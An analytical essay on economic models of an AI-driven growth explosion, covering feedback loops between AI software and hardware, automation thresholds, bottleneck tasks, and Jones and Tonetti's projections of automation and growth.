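With returns of 1 and full automation, the level of software cancels out of the first equation, because the extra AI researchers that better software provides exactly offset the growing difficulty of improving it. Software therefore grows at a rate proportional to hardware. If hardware stayed constant, software would triple every year indefinitely. But hardware improves, partly because AI performs 5% of its research, so software's growth rate keeps rising.

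The last column of the table gives the growth in output that comes directly from extra computing. AI performs 5% of production tasks, and labour's share is 0.6, so each 1% rise in effective compute raises output by 0.03%.

| Years after the shock | Software (start = 1) | Hardware (start = 1) | Output growth from extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 2 | 26 | 2.1 | 8% |
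| 3 | 460 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 4 | 37,000 | 5 | 18% |
| 5 | 54 million | 8.7 | 31% |
| 6 | 10^14 | 20 | 71% |
| 6.9 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The technological loop alone thus takes about seven years, close to the six that Davidson and colleagues obtain with both loops. The economy hardly matters until the end. After six years, the extra computing has only about tripled output, while software has improved a hundred trillionfold.

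The singularity depends on the 5% automation outside software, even though it is small. If AI did no hardware research, human researchers would still improve hardware, and software growth would still rise but stay finite at every date. With 2% of hardware research automated rather than 5%, the singularity in the simplified version arrives after about ten years instead of about seven.

The result also depends on setting the returns to software research at exactly 1. At that value, fully automating software research alone brings the model to the threshold of a singularity, so any automation elsewhere produces one. With returns of 0.8, a singularity requires AI to perform about 3% of tasks elsewhere, and with 0.6 about 6%. The 5% in the simulated shock is enough only if the returns to software research exceed 0.67. GATE's published equation implies 0.44, and with that value the same shock would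 speed up growth only temporarily.

### How fast the model starts

The starting growth rates do not affect whether the explosion condition is met, but they determine how quickly growth proceeds. In the two equations above, halving both rates exactly doubles the time to reach any given point, so the singularity arrives after 14 years instead of seven. Lowering λ while the returns stay the same stretches the timeline in the same way. With λ at 3/4, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, the singularity arrives after a little over nine years.

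These rates are far from the model's steady state. With returns of 1, software can keep growing by 110% a year only if research effort also grows by 110% a year. Companies have recently expanded AI research fast enough for rates like these, but they cannot do so for long. If effort stopped growing and AI did none of the work, software growth in the model would fall from 110% to 52% after one year and to 17% after five. The simulation therefore begins at the peak of a research boom and adds automation there. Automation that came ten years later, after the boom, would start from slower progress and take longer, even if the same condition were met.

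The calibration that matches recent trends implies investment rates of 41% and 25% of output. Davidson and colleagues call these rates unrealistic, so they include a slower alternative in an appendix.

Unrealistic investment is a more serious problem for the uniform shocks than for the software shock. High investment strengthens the economic loop, which the software shock barely needs, as the stripped-down version shows. That version holds the stock of chips constant and leaves out general technology. If AI automates 20% of tasks in every sector, its software and hardware equations would take about 41 years to reach the singularity, compared with nine in the full simulation. With 15% automated in every sector, they would never reach it, because the technological loop alone has a strength of only 0.9. The nine-year and 16-year results therefore depend on a large, immediate flow of money into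 chips. The comparison isn't exact, since the full simulation differs in other ways, but those two dates are less reliable than the six-year one.

### Fixed shares of resources

The simulation gives each use of output and each sector a fixed share of resources, and doesn't move researchers or chips to the sector where they would be most productive. This has little effect on the threshold. In the long run, a constant share of compute grows as fast as total compute, whether the share is 5% or 50%, so the condition for growth to accelerate without limit doesn't include resource shares.

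The dates could move earlier or later as a result. A company that saw its software researchers become thousands of times more productive would move chips from customers to research, which would speed up the research loop. But people who expect to be much richer soon have reason to save less, as GATE's planner does, and this would weaken the economic loop just when the simulated acceleration most depends on it. People might also reserve chips for products they want immediately, or governments might restrict the research.

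The shares of automated tasks are also fixed, so after the initial jump AI takes over no further work, however capable it becomes. The simulation is conservative in this respect, since software that has improved a millionfold could presumably do more than 5% of ordinary tasks. The Cobb-Douglas form, however, overstates growth because it rules out bottleneck tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that when σ is below 1, growth explodes only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

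### What the word "singularity" refers to

A simulation cannot run to infinity, so the code stops when growth reaches 200% a year and treats that as the singularity. The six years are the time until that cutoff. When feedback is strong, using the cutoff hardly changes the date. In the simplified version, output growth from extra computing passes 200% a few months before the equations give an infinite value. More than a year before reaching 200%, it had already passed 30%.

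At that moment, AI does only 5% of production in the simulation, so output can grow by 200% a year only if effective compute grows far faster. If only compute's direct effect on output is counted, software must by then have improved by a factor of more than 10^17. General research and ordinary capital would also add to output growth, but even with their full long-run effects included, the factor would be around 10^10.

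The model has no limits on software, hardware or the number of chips. GATE's default settings cap total software improvement at a factor of 10,000, and the stripped-down simulation passes that level in less than four years, when extra computing adds about 16% a year to output. If software stopped improving there, the strength of the remaining feedback would be only 0.33, and growth would fade without reaching 30%, let alone becoming infinite. With a higher limit, such as the factor of a trillion from the brain-based estimate, software would improve for about two more years, and growth would exceed 30% for less than a year before fading.

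Hardware is a smaller problem in this scenario because its efficiency rises only about 20-fold in six years, well within the 100,000-fold improvement that GATE permits. But better designs increase the world's computing power only as fast as factories can make the chips. Davidson and colleagues list physical constraints on building compute among the factors that will determine whether and how fast growth accelerates, and they present the explosion as a possibility, not a prediction. A limit on software would not change the 13% threshold, which concerns whether growth accelerates while ideas remain to be found, but it would determine how far growth gets before the ideas run out.

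## How far do research tasks that stay human hold growth back?

The 13% threshold assumes that σ is 1. If σ is lower, the tasks that people still do limit the total by an amount that depends on σ, on how much those tasks cost and on whether AI keeps taking them over.

### Infinite productivity on some tasks

Raising both sides of the task formula to the power ρ turns it into a sum with one term for each task. In a competitive market, a task's share of total cost equals its share of that sum. Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive this relation for their model of the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*.

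Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share s of total cost and becomes infinitely productive. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the group's terms shrink to zero as its output grows. The other terms stay as they were and add up to 1 − s of the old sum. Reversing the power gives the gain in total output:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The gain is finite because unlimited output from one group removes only that group's terms from the sum. As σ approaches 1, the exponent and the gain both go to infinity. When σ is zero, the exponent is zero, and unlimited output from the group adds nothing.

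Software accounts for about 2% of American output. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinite productivity in everything that software now does would multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. Balsinde (2026) reports the same figure in a summary of a talk on Jones and Tonetti's work. The table shows the factor by which output would grow for other shares and values of σ.

| Group's share of cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
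|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

The formula keeps the number of people and machines on the other tasks fixed. If the software industry's workers and equipment moved to those tasks, the tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times as many resources. The exponent would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), and the gain from infinite software would be about 4% instead of 2%.

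The calculation also counts only the tasks that software does today. An AI that writes software cheaply might extend it to work that people now do, which would automate new tasks as well as raise productivity on old ones. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of bottleneck tasks. He notes that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

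### A laboratory with a fixed budget

Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and many tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. The laboratory uses a machine wherever it delivers more per dollar than a person, and it divides its budget to make progress as fast as possible. The larger exponent applies because the laboratory can move money away from tasks that have become cheap.

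Labour receives about two thirds of R&D spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the machines' share at one third. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 (1.5²) times as fast. Much of that third pays for buildings and materials that AI cannot replace. If AI did only half of the machines' tasks and became infinitely good at them, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

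AI can also take over tasks from people. Write h for the fraction of today's human tasks that stay human, and m for the factor by which machines become more productive. If machines start with half of all tasks and a third of the budget, and σ is 0.5, Jones's general result simplifies to

speed-up = 2.25 / (h + (1 − h/2) / √m)²

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
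|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

Better machines alone can speed up progress by at most 2.25 times, and giving today's machines every task has the same limit. Large gains therefore need both better machines and more automation. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, and he calculates that this is out of reach until AI takes over about half of the tasks that researchers now do. To reach that speed with 60% of tasks automated, machines must also become roughly 100 times as productive, compared with roughly ten times if 80% are automated.

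Jones uses this result to assess a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who imagines millions of AI geniuses working in a data centre. If σ is 0.5 and more than half of human research tasks require something other than a computer, these geniuses cannot produce a tenfold speed-up. They might do so in pure mathematics or software design, where almost every task is thinking. Jones expects much less in drug development or particle physics.

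All of these figures describe the initial speed-up, which fades as ideas get harder to find. With β at 3.1, a tenfold jump in research effort would eventually leave technology only about twice as high as without the jump. Jones acknowledges that the speed-up can fade, but one of his examples doesn't account for this. In it, AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a 1.44-fold increase, and people are about 50 times as rich after 150 years. A single 1.44-fold rise in research effort would eventually leave technology only about 12% higher than without it, so growth of 2.6% for 150 years requires AI that keeps improving or keeps taking over tasks.

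Jones offers several reasons to think that σ is around 0.5 in research. A value of 0.5 makes the total a harmonic mean, which is how computer scientists calculate the speed of a program whose parts run at different speeds. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Jones studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median close to 0.5. But they measured how the contributions of people on a team combine, so their estimate provides little direct evidence about replacing people with machines.

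Jones also notes that his computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This shows that arithmetic alone was not holding economics back. It is weaker evidence for a particular value of σ, because ideas were also getting harder to find over the same decades, which could have hidden part of the gain from faster computing.

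Bottlenecks also arise between fields, because overall productivity depends most on the fields that advance slowly. Jones therefore expects economy-wide productivity growth to rise tenfold only if AI overcomes bottlenecks in a large share of all research.

### Do experiments limit AI research?

Software research appears to be the easiest kind to automate because it is done on computers. But an AI laboratory also needs computing power to test its ideas, and automating the researchers does not supply it. How much this limits progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments.

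Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI can replace human researchers completely while computing hardware stays constant. Whether software progress then accelerates depends partly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. If σ is above 1, software improves at an accelerating rate when r is above 1, as in the models without bottlenecks. If σ equals 1, r × (1 − γ) must exceed 1, where γ is the weight of experiments in research. With γ at two thirds, r would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, acceleration without limit requires ideas to get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to produce the same acceleration.

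Under the formula for infinite productivity, the ceiling on research effort could be low. If thinking accounts for a third of research costs, experiments account for the rest, and computing is fixed, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would raise research effort by only 50% with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.8, effort would rise to about five times its original level.

The two estimates of σ, 2.58 for raw computing and −0.10 for experiments close in size to the largest model, use the same data, in which laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. Raw computing got cheaper, and buyers who spend more in total on something as its price falls are using it in place of something else, so σ for raw computing is above 1.

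Large experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' salaries because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them, and the estimated σ is near zero.

Statistical noise does not explain the gap. Even with the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu give for each estimate, the 95% range for raw computing starts at about 1.3 and the range for large experiments ends at about 0.7. However, the regression for large experiments has its own weakness, because research computing is a fixed third of training computing in the data and so the same number appears on both sides of the equation. The very close fit is therefore partly automatic, and the estimate of σ depends mainly on whether laboratories employed fewer people when salaries were high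 relative to the price of computing.

The dispute is largely about how big an experiment has to be. Researchers who doubt the bottleneck expect AI to choose experiments more carefully and to learn from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing as AI improves, with each generation learning the same things from smaller experiments, and nobody has measured whether this happens.

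*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds other possible bottlenecks, including training data and the computing needed to run AI researchers. Any of them could weaken the feedback from better AI to better algorithms, so a self-sustaining acceleration may later stop. By the paper's rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI models' overall capability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and is rising. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which may differ from how much it speeds up research.

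### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, so better efficiency is like having more AI researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The standard idea production function does not separate the two, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

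In Tadepalli's model the number of people and the amount of computing stay constant, and σ is below 1. Higher efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because research effort cannot exceed

L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and f is the automated share. This is the ceiling that also appears in GATE. Higher capability alone stops helping too, since it spreads a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. Growth accelerates without limit only if both improve fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, in the same sense as r:

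efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Both must exceed 1. The factor 1 − σ appears because a 1% fall in the human share raises the ceiling by 1/(1 − σ) percent.

Tadepalli measures the growth of research effort by the growth of staff at leading AI laboratories, a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. Four estimates of efficiency growth combine to 0.92 a year, which gives returns of 1.07. The human share of tasks is harder to observe, so Tadepalli infers it from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software.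 The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. With σ at 0.61, the value in GATE, capability returns are 3.45.

On these figures, the main obstacle is efficiency rather than the tasks that AI cannot yet do, since a 6% fall in efficiency returns would end the explosion. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Growth accelerated without limit in 49% of the draws, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

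The evidence behind both returns is thin. The four estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would give returns between 0.1 and 1.4. The link from task length to automation depends on only 15 test tasks that took people longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. It also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, although some short tasks may need judgement that AI lacks.

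The model leaves out experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate is right, software alone would not produce an explosion even with both returns well above 1. The 49% therefore applies only if experiments are not the bottleneck.

### How fast automation has to go

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who derived the 13% threshold, respond to the bottleneck objection by arguing that growth can still accelerate with σ below 1 if tasks are automated fast enough. It is enough for the ratio of human tasks to automated tasks to fall at least 1 − σ times as fast as AI labour per human grows.

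As AI labour becomes more plentiful, the work people do becomes scarcer by comparison and holds back total research effort more. Automation offsets this by letting the same people concentrate on fewer tasks. At exactly the required speed of automation, the two effects cancel and research effort grows as fast as AI labour. With a lower σ, the scarcity of human work holds research back more, so automation has to go faster.

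If AI labour per human triples every year, the ratio has to fall by 42% a year when σ is 0.5 and by 54% a year when σ is 0.3. Starting from an economy in which AI does half the tasks, the largest human share that meets the condition is as follows:

| Growth in AI labour per human | Human share of tasks, σ = 0.5 | Human share of tasks, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 24% | 17% |
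| 100-fold | 9% | 4% |
| 1,000-fold | 3% | 0.8% |
| Million-fold | 0.1% | 0.006% |

The early steps are not especially demanding, since AI that does 50% of tasks when its labour is scarce could plausibly do 76% when its labour is ten times as plentiful. The later steps require AI to take over nearly every task, including those that are hard to describe or that the law reserves for people. Automation this fast would remove the bottleneck, but an explosion would still need returns to research high enough to meet the condition that applies without bottlenecks.

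Tadepalli's estimates let us check whether automation is fast enough to meet the condition of Davidson and colleagues. With people and computing constant, AI labour per human grows at the same rate as efficiency, so the condition holds whenever capability returns exceed efficiency returns. Capability returns are about 3.2 times as high as efficiency returns in the baseline and exceed them in 80% of the draws. If the measurements are right, AI research has recently been automating about three times as fast as the condition requires. The estimates don't show how fast the last tasks will be automated, since METR's tests do not include those tasks.

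The condition fails if there is any task that AI can never do, because the ratio of human to automated tasks then stops falling while AI labour keeps growing. The remaining tasks put a ceiling on research effort, and growth returns to a steady rate. This matters less in practice when fewer tasks remain. If 1% of research tasks stay human forever, research effort can still rise to 10,000 times what people alone could manage when σ is 0.5, and to about 720 times when σ is 0.3. With r at 0.32, these increases would eventually raise technology about 19-fold and eightfold, respectively. If 10% of tasks stay human, the ceilings on research effort fall to 100 times and 27 times.

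## Why do Jones and Tonetti find a slow acceleration?

Human tasks hold growth back less when machines take them over faster. Tadepalli inferred the speed of this automation in AI research from a few years of tests. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, estimate it for the American private economy since 1950 and use that estimate in a model to project future growth.

In their March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the private economy's historical trend, growth speeds up so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people still do some essential tasks.

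### What automation adds to growth

As in GATE, tasks combine with σ below 1, and a firm gives each task to machines or to workers, whichever cost less. Productivity can rise because machines improve at their tasks, because people improve at theirs, or because of something that affects all tasks at once, such as better quality or a better allocation of resources. With the last of these called other productivity, the accounting equation is

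TFP growth = other productivity growth + human improvement + s × machine advantage

Here s is capital's share of income, which is the share of total cost spent on tasks that machines do. Human improvement is the yearly growth in what a worker achieves on the remaining tasks. Machine advantage is how much faster, in percentage points a year, machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

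The equation has no term for replacing a worker with a machine, because a firm switches when the two cost the same and so saves nothing by the switch itself. The gain comes afterwards, as productivity on the task grows at the machine's pace. Jones and Tonetti therefore write that one answer to how much growth automation causes is zero. They compare this with asking how much new companies contribute to growth. The contribution is tiny if only each company's first year counts, and nearly 100% if every company founded since 1900 counts as new.

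American statistics supply two of the numbers. TFP in the private business sector grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. To separate the other terms, Jones and Tonetti use labour-augmenting productivity, which is output per unit of labour adjusted for labour's share of income. It grew by 2.3% a year. Part of that growth came from people concentrating on fewer tasks, which adds x / (1 − σ) a year if machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7%,

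other productivity growth + human improvement = 2.3% − 1.7% / 0.7 = −0.1%

The machine advantage must then be about 3.6 points a year for the accounting equation to produce the observed TFP growth. It is plausible that people hardly improved at their tasks in 70 years, because the statistics already deduct the effect of better education, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better today than in 1950.

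The −0.1% figure is an upper bound and the 3.6 points a lower bound. Both bounds depend on the assumption that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the other tasks people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Hard tasks take people a lot of time, so firms would automate the most labour-intensive tasks first. They say later research could test this.

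### How ChatGPT dated the automation of tasks

Only x has no official statistic, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that finds sources and writes reports, to search the literature on each industry. They asked it to list tasks essential to the industry that people could in principle do, such as assembling engines or installing windscreens. Every task had to exist both in 1950 and today.

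They then used the tool to estimate how far each task was automated in one year of each decade. Estimates could be fractions, such as 35%, when machines did only part of the work. Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates, weighting every task equally. For private business, the automated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.

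The table gives the results for the sectors they studied. The last column comes from an experiment in which firms stop automating in the first year of each period.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth a year | Human tasks automated a year (x) | Machine advantage, at least | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
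| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |

### Freezing the machines' tasks in 1950

In the experiment, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improved as they actually did, but that firms gave them no new tasks after 1950. Because σ is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their money on tasks that get cheaper. Capital's share of income would have fallen from about 35% to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Since that share multiplies the machine advantage, TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage points a year lower than the actual 1.2, a reduction of 87% before rounding.

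Most of the single industries lose less because the experiment freezes their automation only in 1987, so the loss has less time to build up. Agriculture loses just 28% from 1950 because machines already had a large share of its costs and improved only modestly faster than people. In computers, most of the 12.8% TFP growth comes from the baseline terms, which could account for as much as 9 percentage points, so freezing automation removes only a fifth of the growth.

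Research would probably have taken a different direction if firms could not use new machines, so the experiment attributes growth to automation without showing what would have happened. Its result also depends heavily on σ. The 87% becomes 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5. A loss above 100% means that people and everything else together got worse, in this case by 0.9% a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt the combination of a σ of 0.5 and ChatGPT's automation rate. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

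Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3, the elasticity between tasks, on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These estimates should be higher than σ, because firms also give capital more tasks when it gets cheaper. The history of computing also suggests that σ is below 1, though it does not show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6. As computing became very cheap, the share of private business income going to owners of computing equipment peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%.

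### The forward model

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti make automation respond to new ideas. They use the idea production function with λ at 1 and β at 3, close to the economy-wide estimate of Bloom and colleagues. Research effort is a fixed share of total output instead of a number of researchers:

g = a · S · A^(−3), with S a constant fraction of output

Laboratories therefore buy the same mix of human and machine work as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research to the same extent. The stock of ideas, A, initially grows by 1% a year. Machine productivity is proportional to A^4.13 and human productivity to A^0.5, so machines improve by about 4.1% a year at first and people by 0.5%. The exponent of 4.13 reproduces the machines' measured advantage of 3.6 percentage points. The 0.5 is a guess that Jones and Tonetti say they made by introspection.

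The model ranks tasks by how well they suit machines. A firm automates a task once the machine's productivity advantage outweighs its cost relative to a worker. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve workers, and growth raises wages, so firms keep automating tasks that suit machines less well. The extra output pays for more research, which leads to further automation. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. In the model, the economy invests 20% of output in capital, 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, and the population grows by 1% a year.

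What happens in the long run depends on how well machines can do the very last tasks, about which past data are silent. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate three cases:

- People do 3% of tasks forever. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks.
- Machines can do every task, and they take over the last one at a finite date. Capital then produces everything, including more capital, and growth explodes.
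- The human share keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at about 36%. This is their baseline.

Jones and Tonetti run all three cases on the history of private business and then on the history of the computer sector. In the computer sector, the machine advantage is 9.5 points and the exponent on machine productivity rises from 4.13 to 9.96.

| Baseline case | Private-business history | Computer-sector history |
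|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Income in 2040, relative to steady 2% growth | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| Income in 2060, relative to steady 2% growth | 1.13 times | Infinite shortly before |
| Long-run growth | 19% a year | No steady rate |

With the private-business history, Jones and Tonetti project growth of only 2.5% by 2075. Their income figures imply that growth reaches 2.5% sooner, because for income to be 13% higher in 2060 than under steady 2% growth, growth must average about 2.3% for 40 years. With the computer-sector history, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in 2050 is 7.4 times as high as under steady growth.

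The simulations start in 2020, so the explosion is better described as coming roughly 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve as computers did. The label "computers" is also somewhat misleading, because Jones and Tonetti apply the computer industry's machine advantage to the whole economy but leave out the baseline improvement of up to 9 points that accounts for most of the industry's growth. The simulated economy therefore starts with 4.2% growth, while TFP alone grew by 12.8% a year in the computer industry.

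In the private-business simulation, the three cases look the same for about 75 years because a permanent human share of 3% of tasks still leaves much room for growth. People who now do 19% of tasks could concentrate on 3%, which by the model's formula would raise income per person about 17-fold, even without their own slow improvement. If the human share keeps falling at its historical 1.7% a year, it will take about 109 years to reach 3%. At the computer sector's 4% a year, it would take about 46 years, so the difference between the three cases appears within decades.

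### An index of the feedback

For the baseline case, Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the flywheel in one number, Φ. Suppose that output rises by 1%. Research spending also rises by 1%, which with β at 3 eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. Each extra percent of ideas makes machines θ_k percent more productive and people θ_l percent, where θ_k and θ_l are the exponents 4.13 and 0.5. If s is capital's long-run share of income, this raises output directly by s · θ_k + (1 − s) · θ_l percent. The economy then accumulates more capital, which multiplies the gain by 1 / (1 − s), as in the economic loop of Davidson and colleagues. The percentage that comes back to output is

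Φ = (λ / β) × (θ_l + s / (1 − s) × θ_k)

With s at 0.36 (0.364 before rounding), the private-business history gives (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) / 3, or 0.95. The computer-sector history gives 2.06. As in the condition of Davidson and colleagues, growth settles down if the index is below 1. Income per person grows Φ times as fast as total output, and total output grows as fast as income per person plus population (n), so the long-run rate is

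growth of income per person = Φ · n / (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1% / 0.05 = 19% a year

This long-run growth rate deserves little weight because its denominator is so close to zero that small changes in Φ change the result a lot. A Φ of 0.94 would give 16%, and a Φ of 0.96 would give 24%. The economy also approaches the long-run rate extremely slowly. In a simplified calculation with the model's equations, growth takes nearly two centuries to reach 10%.

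In the model, the capital share in this formula settles at 1 / (μ(1 − σ)), where μ measures how steeply machines' abilities fall off towards the hardest tasks. The March draft lists μ as 3.46 and a second parameter, μ0, as 3.93, but the table has apparently swapped the two labels. Only 3.93 yields a share of 0.36, which the simulations also approach, so Jones and Tonetti's Φ of 0.95 is correct. Using 3.46 gives a share of 0.41 and raises Φ to 1.13, and private-business history would then lead to an explosion. A modest difference in the capital share is therefore enough to move the model from steady to explosive growth.

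For the computer-sector history, the rule for the time to a singularity, with Φ − 1 as the exponent, gives 1 / (1.06 × 0.042), or 23 years. In the full simulation, the singularity takes almost 40 years to arrive. Jones and Tonetti call the rule a rough approximation because it tracks one quantity, while their model tracks two. They attribute the long wait to the weak links that machines still have to remove.

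### Why little happens in the first decades

A different part of the calibration explains much of the slow start in the private-business case. The simulation begins almost exactly in balance. Output grows by 3% a year (2% per person and 1% from population), so research spending also grows by 3%. With β at 3, that is just enough to keep ideas growing at their initial rate of 1%, so growth doesn't speed up at first.

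Growth accelerates because Jones and Tonetti assume that a decline in other productivity gradually ends. With human improvement set at 0.5%, the model needs other productivity to fall by 0.6% a year to match the past, and they let this decline fade slowly to zero. Each point of such productivity growth eventually adds 1 / (1 − 0.36), or nearly 1.6, points to income growth, so ending the decline adds about 0.9 points. That is as much as the entire rise from 2.0% to 2.9% that the simulation shows over several decades. If the decline continued, the model's equations, with capital growing in step with output, would keep growth at 2% or let it drift a little lower for the rest of the century. The flywheel starts to contribute once faster growth has raised research spending.

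Jones and Tonetti suggest that a growing misallocation of resources could explain the drag. They assume that the drag fades, but nothing in the historical accounts indicates that it will. In slides from May 2026, Jones describes a pessimistic possibility in which electricity, engines and the internet only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same for a while longer. A permanent drag in Jones and Tonetti's model would produce a similar result.

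### Three sets of numbers in five months

The headline results have changed with each revision. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and simulated only the history of the private business sector. In the March draft, they lowered σ to 0.3 and added the computer sector. The May slides contain newer numbers.

| Private-business history, baseline case | σ | TFP growth lost if automation stops in 1950 | Φ | Income above trend in 2040 | Income above trend in 2060 |
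|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 0.5 | 134% | 1.40 | 4% | 19% |
| March draft | 0.3 | 87% | 0.95 | 3% | 13% |
| May slides | Not given | Not given | Not given | 4% | 15% |

Jones and Tonetti's January draft cites a 2022 survey of capital-labour estimates to support an elasticity of substitution around 0.5. Their March draft uses 0.3, citing the same survey for that mean, so the change did not come from new data. The lower value cut the gain from making all thinking work, which they put at a third of the economy, infinitely productive from 50% to 18%.

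Φ dropped from well above 1 to just below it between drafts, so the baseline's long-run prediction changed from infinite income to steady growth. The forecasts for 2040 and 2060 hardly moved because both drafts fit the model to the same past. A higher σ gives a stronger flywheel, but matching slow historical growth then requires a larger drag, which was 1.5% a year in the January draft. For the next few decades, the assumption that AI continues the historical pattern matters more than the exact strength of the weak links.

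A departure from the pattern changes the forecast substantially. In an experiment that the March draft no longer includes, Jones and Tonetti raised research productivity once, by 25%. Simulated income was then 22% above trend after 20 years instead of 4%, or about one extra percentage point of growth a year. They wrote that the 25% figure was somewhat arbitrary.

The fast scenario has become faster. In his May slides, Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on chips, and shows growth rising from 4.7% to 7.3% and then 13%. A July critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), dates the 13% to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ should slow the model down, so Jones and Tonetti have presumably changed other inputs too. The March draft is the latest full version whose equations and parameters can be checked against each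 other.

### How much depends on ChatGPT

The January draft opened by warning that ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was the weakest part of the results, and that better measurement could change them. In March, Jones and Tonetti still called the measurement heroic. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, but the March draft gives no margin of error. Their appendix describes lists of 150 tasks, but its sample instructions ask for 100, which also suggests that the procedure is unfinished.

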